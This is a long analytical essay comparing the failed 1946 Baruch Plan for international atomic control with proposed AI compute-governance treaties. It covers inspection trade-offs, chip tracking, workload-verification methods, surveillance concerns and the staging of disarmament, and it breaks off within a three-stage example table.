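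Scientists qualified the claim within two weeks of the report's release. Groves convened twelve Manhattan Project experts, including Oppenheimer, and the government issued their statement on 9 April (reproduced in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a plant for removing the denaturant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had such a plant would need only months. The scientists thought it unwise to count on even a year unless others could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed. They added that some denatured material would still explode, though with far less force, and that denaturing alone could not provide safety.

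For security reasons, nobody told the public what the denaturants were. Jones traces the idea of denaturing plutonium to a wartime setback. In 1944 Los Alamos tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it contained plutonium-240, an isotope that splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. Stray neutrons can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart before most of the material has reacted. The laboratory therefore had to abandon one bomb design and develop a faster one, which the United States used at Nagasaki. After the war, it seemed to follow that plutonium containing a lot of plutonium-240 would be useless for making bombs.

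A bomb made with denatured plutonium would have been less powerful and less predictable, but not useless. In 1976 Jones and his colleagues found two declassified memos from 1945. According to one of them, the Nagasaki bomb would have exploded with the force of about one kiloton even if the chain reaction had started at the worst possible moment. Jones puts the lethal area of such an explosion at about 30 per cent of Hiroshima's. So somebody in the American project had worked out that denaturing was a weak safeguard before the consultants met. Later in 1976 government weapons scientists said publicly that denatured plutonium was a fallacy, and in 1977 the government revealed that it had successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) confirms that virtually any mixture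 of plutonium isotopes can be used in a bomb, though some are less convenient. Parts of the nuclear industry still argue that such a bomb would be impractical.

Denaturing works better for uranium than for plutonium, because uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 cannot be used in a bomb. Most nuclear power stations now use such a mixture. But as the reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which is also a bomb material.

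None of this caused the plan to fail in 1946. Baruch told the United Nations that denaturing had been "overestimated by the public as a safety measure", and the majority on the Commission would accept denaturing only if it proved technically feasible. But if governments had adopted the consultants' version, the Authority would have leased plutonium to national power stations in the belief that it was harmless, and the warning time would have been much shorter than two or three years.

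### What Baruch changed

Baruch's team disliked the idea of international mines. His mining engineer, Fred Searls, did not believe one body could manage every source of uranium. Mining executives warned that wages would be disrupted and that so many nationalities would be hard to manage. John Hancock, another of Baruch's advisers, argued that a country would never hand over mines that mattered to its economy just because they yielded some uranium as a by-product. He wanted more inspection and less international ownership. Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Wu reports that the two men never settled the point.

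In his speech of 14 June, Baruch asked for the Authority to have "dominion", a vaguer word than "ownership", over uranium and thorium. The form of control would vary with the geology and economics of each deposit. A later American memorandum specified that the Authority would own all uranium and thorium once mined, but nations could go on running the mines under the Authority's supervision. Baruch also insisted on "adequate ingress and egress for all qualified representatives of the Authority".

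This concession to private industry weakened the consultants' warning system. If a country may lawfully run a uranium mine, the mine's existence is not evidence of a violation, and inspectors have to go back to tracking the ore. Baruch had satisfied the mine owners by adding more inspection, which the consultants had tried to keep to a minimum.

The Commission's majority took a similar position. In its first report, in December 1946, it did not require international ownership of mines or of ore still in the ground, but it wanted controls from the moment the ore was mined. In the second report, in September 1947, it insisted that no nation or individual could have property rights in the extracted material, the nuclear fuel or the dangerous plants. The agency would hold them in trust for all the signatories.

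### What the Soviet Union refused and later offered

In the autumn of 1946, the Commission's scientific committee found no technical bar to effective control. It left the politicians to choose between inspection and ownership as the way to guard the material. Both governments could accept the finding because it committed them to little.

The politicians then had to define inspection, and the majority in the Commission's main working committee defined it broadly. Their definition included watching everything that went in and out of a plant, and searching for secret work by ground and aerial survey. They wrote that the search for hidden plants was where the needs of an international agency would conflict with national sovereignty.

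Gromyko had already rejected inspection on that ground in July 1946, when he told a committee of the Commission that it was incompatible with the sovereignty of states and that its importance was "greatly exaggerated". He said the only real method of control was cooperation among the United Nations. He objected even more strongly to international ownership, and after the first report he called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", arguing that foreign managers would interfere in a country's internal life. Baruch had replied to the argument from sovereignty in October, saying that every treaty limits sovereignty a little and that nations sign treaties of their own free will. This was a fair legal answer, but it did not address what the Soviet government stood to lose.

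The Soviet government stood to lose a good deal from inspection. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, thought the regime regarded Western ignorance of the country's real condition as one of its greatest assets. Between 1946 and 1954, a foreigner who was neither a diplomat nor a communist could hardly get in. Ulam believed the government was hiding weakness above all, since the war had left it with an enormous amount to rebuild. It was also hiding a bomb programme, which Stalin had sped up after Hiroshima. Some Americans hoped inspection would do more than find uranium. John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, wondered whether the plan might be a way "to alter Russia's closed society", but Acheson discouraged the idea.

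In its proposals of June 1947, the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspection, which Gromyko had dismissed a year earlier. From then on the argument was about how much inspection there should be. The Soviet Union would admit inspectors at set intervals but would not let them live in the country.

The majority tried to make its own version less alarming. Its second report contained 21 proposals on the rights and limits of inspectors. Six of them dealt with the search for secret plants, and some of these required the agency to show probable cause and get a warrant from a national or international court. Even so, inspectors could have visited "any accessible place", and the Soviet Union still refused.

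The majority concluded in its third report, in May 1948, that the Soviet proposals did not provide an adequate basis for a control system. American officials described them as "concerned chiefly with bookkeeping and reports", and the majority complained that they "virtually ignored" secret facilities. The complaint was reasonable, because inspectors who visit a government's declared plants at fixed intervals are unlikely to find an undeclared one.

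### The transparency-security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a general explanation for deadlocks like this one. Arms races are expensive, and both sides would often be better off if they agreed to stop. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because it doesn't explain why governments so often refuse inspections that could prove their honesty.

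In a mathematical model of inspection, one state can invest in new weapons, with a small chance of success in each round. A second state watches for signs of this and can respond by attacking or by arming itself. If the first state admits inspectors, the second is more likely to catch it cheating. But inspectors also see things that would help the second state in a war, such as weak points in a military base.

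A deal that depends on inspection therefore needs enough monitoring that states don't gain by cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal (the security requirement). If the minimum needed for transparency is higher than the maximum that security allows, no level of monitoring will work.

This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the model. Suppose the monitored state gains 60 points if it builds a weapon undetected and loses 40 if the inspectors catch it. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, cheating gains it 10 points on average (half of 60 minus half of 40). Cheating stops being profitable only when the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent.

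The monitoring state gets 45 points from keeping the deal. It could instead attack using what its inspectors have learned, and the more they have seen, the better the attack would go. If the attack is worth 90 points multiplied by the chance of detection, the state gains more by attacking than by keeping the deal once that chance rises above 50 per cent.

| Chance of detecting a secret weapon | Average gain from cheating | Value of attacking (the deal is worth 45) | What goes wrong |
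|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 36 | The monitored state cheats |
| 50% | 10 | 45 | The monitored state cheats |
| 55% | 5 | 49.5 | One cheats and the other attacks |
| 60% | 0 | 54 | The monitoring state attacks |
| 70% | −10 | 63 | The monitoring state attacks |

The deal fails, even though both states would prefer it to an arms race, because the chance of detection would have to be at least 60 per cent and at most 50. If the inspectors found a method that revealed fewer military secrets, so that the attack was worth only 70 points multiplied by the chance of detection, the maximum would rise to about 64 per cent. Any chance of detection between 60 and 64 per cent would then make the deal possible.

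If monitoring gave away no military secrets, there would be no maximum amount of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is then always possible in their model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the two sides can agree on as much monitoring as they need. They show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

Detecting violations takes more inspection when the forbidden activity is easy to hide or looks like civilian work. A state will accept less inspection when it is secretive and the sites that inspectors must visit hold other secrets. Both problems applied to the Soviet Union in 1946. Atomic power and atomic weapons shared most of their plants, and the Soviet government kept almost everything about the country secret. An aerial survey that could find a hidden mine could also find airfields and factories, and the United States, the only country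 with atomic bombs, would have seen at least some of the results.

International ownership was partly a way to get more warning from less inspection. If every national reactor were illegal, an observer would only have to see that one existed to know there was a violation. But the Authority would also have had foreign staff living near its plants and surveyors with a right to go anywhere, so it is unclear whether ownership would have exposed the Soviet Union more or less than inspection. The inspection that Moscow offered in 1947 would have exposed much less and detected much less. In terms of the example, Moscow was offering less than 50 per cent, while Washington wanted more than 60.

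Coe and Vaynman do not study the Baruch Plan in detail, but they argue that the trade-off affected negotiations throughout the Cold War. One of their cases is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. They conclude that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. Another case is the period between the world wars, when the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections, but could not limit armies or air forces.

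A simpler explanation for 1946 is that the Soviet Union was building a bomb and wanted to hide it. The two motives are hard to separate, since either would have led Gromyko to refuse. Soviet behavior after 1949 suggests that secrecy about the bomb was not the whole reason. By then the world knew that the Soviet Union had one, yet Stalin and his successors kept resisting intrusive inspections for decades. Summerscales credits satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling with ending the deadlock, because they let governments watch nuclear activity from a distance. The model predicts roughly this, since such monitoring does not require a state to let inspectors in.

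Domestic politics can also matter. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an agreement, sometimes one with intensive verification. The negotiators of 1946 had no such opportunity in Moscow, where Stalin remained in power until 1953.

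## Inspection in AI control plans

An AI inspector would have to establish where the chips are, what they are running, and what research is under way. The MIRI draft agreement and Plan A both depend on this. Neither would put the chips under international ownership, so both rely on watching facilities that somebody else runs, an approach the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants thought hopeless for atomic energy.

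### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues would leave the search for existing chips to the intelligence and police agencies of the coalition's members. These agencies would combine sales records, compulsory reports from owners, data on electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. They could also carry out challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a site it suspects. New chips would be easier to track, because inspectors could start counting at the factory.

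Plan A takes much the same approach, but the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by someone who wrote parts of the plan, the two governments would order chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check. Owners would move their existing chips to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could visit. Most AI chips already sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records should lead to most of the rest. The AI Futures team estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent.

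The team assumes that a cheating government would use the other 1.5 per cent to build the most dangerous military AI it could. It calculates that gaining a decisive advantage this way would take more than a decade, which is one reason Plan A does not try to hold AI back indefinitely. Both figures are the team's own estimates, and nobody has yet attempted such a search. The estimate of a decade also depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Plan A would make the best algorithms public.

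### Chips compared with uranium

Chips are easier to find than uranium was, because new uranium deposits could be discovered, while chips come from a handful of factories that take years to build. Companies such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China run these factories. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects.

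But chips are harder than plutonium to account for once inspectors have found them. If a government takes plutonium from a civilian plant, inspectors can measure the shortfall in the plant's stock. A chip can be used to train a forbidden model one day and run a customer chatbot the next, without anything going missing. Inspectors therefore need to know where every chip is and also monitor, almost continuously, what it is being used for.

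The compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. Inspectors would therefore have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers.

Training a leading AI model on consumer devices seems some way off. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the AI Futures team estimates that it would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could use in secret. If production of consumer devices looked likely to double, Plan A would have governments cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. The redesigned chips would resemble denatured nuclear fuel. Denaturing did not make plutonium safe, so governments would want to test the chips very thoroughly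 before relying on them.

### Checking what the chips are running

Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Under the MIRI draft agreement, inspectors would first determine whether chips were doing inference or training new models. Plan A would start with sites that only do inference and add monitored training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that verifying that nobody is training anything is the easier task and could support a worldwide pause. Letting some training continue would require checking that it stays within an agreed limit, which is probably harder.

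Training and inference look different from outside the chip. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while inference mostly involves fairly small requests and answers. Plan A would have operators of inference-only sites remove the fast connections between racks of chips, which training needs much more than inference does. Devices called network taps would record the traffic on the remaining cables. Inspectors could then have a separate computer repeat the work behind some of the recorded answers to check whether an approved model produced them.

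Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the recorded computation. If one per cent of the recorded answers did not come from an approved model, 500 random checks would have a better than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. A forbidden training run requires an enormous amount of computation, so even a small sample should expose it if the records are complete.

### Checking research

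Scher and colleagues would ban certain research by law and rely on interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and other sources to detect violations. This is the closest either plan comes to the tracking of scientists that the consultants of 1946 disliked. It is also the weakest of the three checks, because an interviewer can learn that a forbidden project exists but can hardly establish that none does. Chip controls would help a little, since researchers usually need compute to test their ideas.

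AI Futures would avoid the problem by requiring companies to publish all their AI research. Inspectors would then look for unpublished research, which is still difficult. But a government would gain less from secret research if it were competing with everyone else's shared results.

### What the inspected state would expose

The three checks would put different secrets at risk. The model weights in the table below are the numbers that a training run adjusts. Anyone with a copy can run the model.

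| | Military work | Trade secrets | Model weights | Citizens' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding the chips** | Where the armed forces keep their computers, and how many they have | Who buys chips, and plans for expansion | Not exposed | Hardly exposed |
| **Checking what they run** | What the armed forces use AI for | Training methods and software | At risk if the inspectors' equipment holds a copy | People's questions and the answers, if inspectors can read the traffic |
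| **Checking research** | Names and projects of military researchers | Unpublished ideas | Hardly exposed | Researchers' own contacts and messages |

A government that lists its data centres for inspectors also gives its rival a list of targets. The list reveals little about the largest sites, because satellites can already see them. It would reveal more about military data centres, but a government that exempted those would do little to reassure its rival.

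Weights may be easier to protect than ideas. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, comes to eight trillion bits. If the inspectors' equipment could send out only 1,000 bits a second, sending the model would take about 250 years. Sending a ten-page description of a new training method would take about four minutes. Such a leak would do less harm under Plan A, because the method would already be public. Under the MIRI draft agreement, companies would still have trade secrets to lose.

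### Vaynman and Volpe on dual-use technology

Vaynman, who helped develop the model of the transparency-security trade-off, and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that the severity of this problem depends partly on the technology. If outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, inspectors have to look more closely. If the armed forces and the economy use it for many different purposes, a close look reveals a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call these two properties distinguishability and integration. They examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, and found this pattern:

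| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

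Anti-satellite weapons fall in the bottom right-hand corner, called the "dead zone". American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban them three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and by then both armies and businesses depended on satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information inspections disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk".

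The damage from inspection depends on where the inspectors have to go as well as on the technology, which is why nuclear technology can be a manageable case despite what happened in 1946. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mostly visited declared nuclear plants, which reveal little about the rest of a country's defences. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider security risk. By contrast, the majority on the UN Atomic Energy Commission had wanted inspectors to search the Soviet Union, which was hiding almost everything, for undeclared sites too.

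Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to end up in the dead zone. They argued that military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, and that both will be everywhere. They suggested that governments regulate how states use AI and stop trying to limit which AI systems they have.

They may be too pessimistic about these plans. Their 24 cases exclude components such as microprocessors and general technologies such as electricity, so their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. They acknowledge that most of these excluded technologies would also belong in the dead zone, and that states had little reason to limit them.

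The MIRI draft agreement bans all training above a certain size, so inspectors would not have to tell military AI from civilian AI. The consultants of 1946 took the same approach when they proposed to make every national uranium mine illegal. This approach works only if the armed forces get no exemption. It also does not reduce AI's integration into the economy and government, since the same data centres hold the work of banks, hospitals and ministries. At best, it puts AI in the same position as warships and aircraft, on which governments reached agreements by keeping inspectors at a distance.

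### Checking a claim without seeing the data

Inspectors can monitor a data centre from a distance in ways that had no equivalent in 1946. One of the simplest methods uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data, but changing the data changes the hash. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on every data cable entering or leaving a data centre, which would compute hashes of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash, and a facility designed to protect privacy would check it.

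*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a broader design of this kind. The inspecting side receives only hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Checks run on computers with no outside connection, and the two sides never have to trust the same piece of digital equipment. This matters because the United States and China are unlikely to agree on who should make it. Monitoring traffic inside a data centre as well would be harder, because there is so much of it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps for this would add 0.2 to 1.5 per cent to the cost of building the centre.

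A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to one model and then prove that a given answer came from it. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. They have taken a great deal of computing to produce, but inspectors would need only a few. If a proof took a million times as much computing as the answer itself, and inspectors demanded proofs for one answer in a billion, the proofs would add only 0.1 per cent to the total computing. However, proving that an answer came from a particular model doesn't show what else the chips were doing.

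Measurements of electric current could help fill that gap. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a coil around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. He showed a detection program only permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when he disguised the training in five different ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. The sensor reads none of the data on the chip.

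The same program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips, each with its own sensor, would have over 1,000 false alarms an hour unless inspectors found a way to combine the readings. The method also needs a trustworthy recording of permitted work to compare against. Kimpson found that a corrupt recording could make the program miss training without any warning.

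In principle, privacy-preserving methods widen the range of acceptable deals, because they raise the upper limit on monitoring in Coe and Vaynman's model. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the rules the United States and China can propose will largely depend on what they can verify. It also argues that totals, such as the share of compute that goes to training, are not enough to rule out secret development. If so, inspectors will need quite detailed evidence, and privacy-preserving methods will have more information to protect.

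The gain is mostly theoretical so far. No state has accepted a deal because of these methods, and an experiment with five disguises is a much easier test than evasion by a government with billions to spend. The methods also apply only to what the chips are running, so a government would still have to reveal where its military computers are and let its researchers be interviewed.

### How soon the methods could be ready

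Harack and colleagues studied which AI agreements states could verify in practice. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. They found that states could verify some agreements with today's methods, including agreements to pool resources for a shared international project. States could also verify agreements to share chips or knowledge about risks, if they accepted the danger of misuse.

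Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres may compute, which both plans need, but could do so after about five years of serious effort, and possibly sooner. One scheme would require special hardware in every data centre, plus a separate centre that both sides had checked and could trust with private computations. Harack and colleagues were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expected verification to remain limited even after five years.

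Astral Codex Ten gives a shorter estimate of one to two years for the technology in Plan A, though its author has recommended grants to organisations building it. Some of the work has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which repeats computations from a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures.

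As of December 2026 none of this was ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. This might expose fewer secrets, because a data centre that is switched off has no traffic to read. But it would take away the AI services that people already use, which both plans are meant to preserve.

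Members of the AI Futures team have since proposed a smaller first step. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, found that a basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have more reason to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Companies that accept such audits would give inspectors some practice, but opening a government's data centres to a rival is a much bigger step than opening an American firm's records to an auditor.

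### The surveillance objection

Measures that keep a state's secrets from its rival do not protect citizens from their own government. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of Plan A, argues that the plan's network taps would make it technically trivial for governments to read almost anything people do with AI. The AI Futures team expects the whole economy to run on AI, so this would include business plans, engineering and political campaigns. The essay compares this access to letting the government see every file on your computer.

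Plan A offers consumers some privacy through zero data retention, under which companies do not store what users type. According to the essay, this guarantee is weak. Plan A would cap the computing power with full zero data retention at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, but would allow the equivalent of up to 100 billion without any zero data retention. It also has elaborate measures to stop governments from leaving the deal, but none to make them keep their promise on privacy.

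Astral Codex Ten defends the chip rules by comparing them to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, and most people never notice. The blog expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few per cent. It concedes that the rules have real drawbacks, including a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. It also points out that AI companies already monitor conversations, and that OpenAI staff had debated whether to alert the authorities about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. These points are a fair answer to people who object to registering chips, but they hardly address the taps.

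In reply to the essay, a member of the AI Futures team argued that surveillance would be worse under nearly all the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of how they used it. He accepted that governments might adopt Plan A and then drop the privacy protections, but thought the same was true of the other plans. He also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with much wider use of zero data retention.

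The comparison with other plans does not answer the complaint that nothing would hold governments to their promise. His last concession is more useful because it implies that verification does not require governments to read most of what people write. A treaty could then limit inspectors to hashes and electrical readings from the start. But checking hashes conflicts with zero data retention, because the operator must keep users' data at least until the inspectors have chosen their samples.

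## The order of steps in 1946: who would give up what first

Even if the two governments had agreed on how much inspection to allow, they would still have needed years to get from one of them having atomic bombs to neither having them. At some points during those years, one side would have given up more than the other. If the other side had then walked out, the side that had given up more would have been worse off than when it started. The dispute over staging was about which side would take this risk.

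James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, noticed the difficulty in November 1945, when Vannevar Bush gave him a plan for international control. Byrnes liked the plan, according to the US Department of Energy's history *Search for a Policy on International Control*, but he asked Bush and General Groves what the United States would do "with our bombs in the meantime". Their answer took a day and was more generous than anything Baruch offered seven months later.

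### From Bush's stages to Baruch's

In the first stage of Bush's plan, every country would open its research laboratories to foreign scientists. In the second, countries would exchange practical information, such as industrial uses, while the United Nations set up inspections. In the last, all countries would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Zaidi and Dafoe identify this as the first plan to put American disarmament at the end of a staged process.

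A staged plan also suited American politics. In polls from late September 1945, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Stages let Truman support international control without promising to disclose anything important soon.

In December a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky kept the stages of Bush's plan but allowed a new one to begin before the previous one was complete. This overlap would have shortened the time either side was exposed, because the United States could have started giving something up while inspectors were still at work in the Soviet Union. Byrnes took this version to the Moscow conference.

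The text that came out of Moscow was stricter and required each stage to be completed successfully before the next began. The United States had pressed hard for stages, and Wu reports that the Soviet side accepted them mainly in exchange for the link between the new commission and the Security Council. Nobody had yet settled what the stages would be. Time's *International Safety in a Package* took them to be the commission's four subjects, in the order the text listed them. On that reading, countries would have eliminated their atomic weapons before inspections began, which was close to the order that Gromyko later proposed and Washington would never accept.

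The consultants who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have preferred to leave stages out. They knew the change had to be orderly, but they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan and wanted the stages to emerge from the negotiations. Acheson's committee insisted on including them. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the United States gave up the bomb all at once, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. Acheson expected crises with Moscow, any of which might wreck the plan halfway, and he saw the early stages as a test of whether other countries would keep their word. Groves wanted the stages spelled out as fully as possible, to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants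 gave in, partly because they feared somebody else would write the section if they refused.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report separated the steps that had to come in a fixed order from those that governments could negotiate. The only fixed early step was for the Atomic Development Authority to find and control the world's uranium and thorium before it did much else, since control of the plants would mean little if a government had ore that nobody knew about. Governments could negotiate the rest, including the date on which the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee suggested in its covering letter, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces in part, that the Authority could take control of raw materials first, then industrial production, and then explosives. The letter added that the plan did not require bomb-making to stop when the Authority began work, though the plan did not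 require it to continue either.

The consultants acknowledged that under this order, American plants, stockpiles and bombs would stay where they were for most of the transition. If the effort collapsed, they wrote, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". They meant this to reassure Americans, but the State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could also read that the plan's failure would leave the United States ahead.

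Baruch kept this order. In his speech of 14 June, a survey of uranium and thorium was among the Authority's earliest tasks, and the United States would give up its bombs last. Two American memoranda that followed added little and did not say when it would give up its existing bombs.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the early survey created a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets at the start and the United States could then have abandoned the process having given up little. They seem right about the effect, but they describe the step as a survey of Soviet resources, whereas Baruch asked for a survey of the whole world. He took the idea from the consultants, who had technical reasons for it. The survey would have exposed more about the Soviet Union because its government had much more to hide.

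### Gromyko's order

The Gromyko Plan shifted the risk to the United States. Only the United States had bombs, and it would have had to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking force, before a control system existed and perhaps before anyone had agreed on one. According to Wu, the Soviet side itself recognised that the first agreement could not guarantee a second one on control.

The Soviet position softened little over the next two years, and at one point it may have hardened. According to a March 1947 press report, Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, Gromyko demanded that the United States destroy its stocks and stop production before a treaty could be signed. This goes further than his draft of June 1946, but the short wire report may have misreported his demand.

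Gromyko gave his fullest reasons in a speech on 16 June 1948, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He argued that the only possible purpose of control was to enforce a ban, so the decision to ban the weapons had to come first. Inspection could supplement the ban but had to be subordinate to it. To those who said a country might sign the ban and then cheat, he replied that one could say the same of any international agreement.

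This is logical, since inspectors need a rule to enforce, but a single treaty can contain both the rule and the inspectors, as the majority on the UN Atomic Energy Commission wanted. His answer on cheating is weaker. Countries sign many agreements that others could break, because they can tolerate the damage if that happens. But if the United States had destroyed its bombs and the Soviet Union had then secretly built some, the Soviet Union might have had an atomic monopoly.

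### Wallace's criticism and the American reply

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former vice-president, was the best-known American critic of the order of steps in Baruch's plan. On 23 July 1946 he wrote a long letter to Truman, which survives in abridged form as *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946). He asked for a treaty with "a definite sequence of events", and thought that on this question the trend was towards deadlock. He noted that the Russians insisted on getting something visible in return for every concession. Baruch's plan promised them something in return only at the end, and gave no date.

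Historians often quote a version of his complaint that compares the negotiations to a card game. In it, the Soviet Union holds only two cards, American ignorance of Soviet uranium and of Soviet scientific progress. The United States asks to see both at once and will decide afterward whether to go on playing.

Wallace also asked how American conduct looked from abroad. The United States was testing bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific and producing more of them, along with long-range bombers, while offering to give them all up later. He asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb and they did not. But he also conceded, according to *Wallace Again*, a press report of the letter in Papers Past, that Moscow might prefer to stall until it was an atomic equal.

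The letter became public on 18 September, and two days later Truman demanded Wallace's resignation over his views on foreign policy. On 2 October Baruch told reporters that Wallace's account of the plan was either "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had "created the impasse", according to an editors' note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*.

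Baruch gave a better reply in a speech that month, asking why America alone should make sacrifices "by way of unilateral disarmament" and saying that if equal sacrifice was needed, every country should take part. Truman had told him in July that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure that nobody else could arm. Both men were answering Gromyko, and their reply is strong against his plan. It does not answer Wallace, who was asking for a definite sequence of steps, not for the United States to disarm first. The Americans never supplied that sequence. When Soviet delegates asked when the United States would give up its bombs, the majority answered that this would happen at the stage that would "clearly signify to the world" that the safeguards protected everybody.

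The two sides did not even agree on what giving up a bomb meant. The Soviet Union wanted the Commission's first report amended to call for the destruction of all finished and unfinished weapons. The report used the word "disposal", which meant taking the bombs apart and putting the uranium or plutonium to peaceful use. The American delegate said the real issue was who controlled this material, because a country that kept it could make new bombs. The Soviet delegate agreed that nobody should destroy the material but would not discuss control separately from destruction. The group failed to agree on a definition of "destruction".

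The American delegate was right about the material, but his point also weakens the American case. If a country can rebuild its bombs from material it still holds, destroying them first is a smaller sacrifice than Truman's remark about the gun suggests. The United States would also have kept its plants and trained staff, while the Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its uranium mines secret again once the Americans had seen a map of them. The Soviet opening move was therefore harder to reverse, though the American one would have been more dangerous in the short run.

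### A three-stage example

The following example reduces Baruch's order of steps to three stages. It uses invented points to measure how much better or worse off each side is than it would be with no deal. The completed deal is worth 20 points to each side.

| Stage just completed | What the Soviet Union has lost | What the United States has lost | Soviet score | American score | What each would gain by quitting now |
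|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Survey of uranium** | Secrecy about its ore and its progress | Some scientific information | −10 | 20 | The Soviet Union avoids losing another 20 at stage 2; the United States keeps what it has learned |
| **2. Transfer of mines and plants** | Its own route to a bomb | Very little more | −30 | 50 | The Soviet Union has nothing left to withhold; the United States keeps its bombs and is 30 better off than if it finished |
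| **3. Disposal of bombs** | Nothing more | Its bombs | 20 | 20 | Neither gains |

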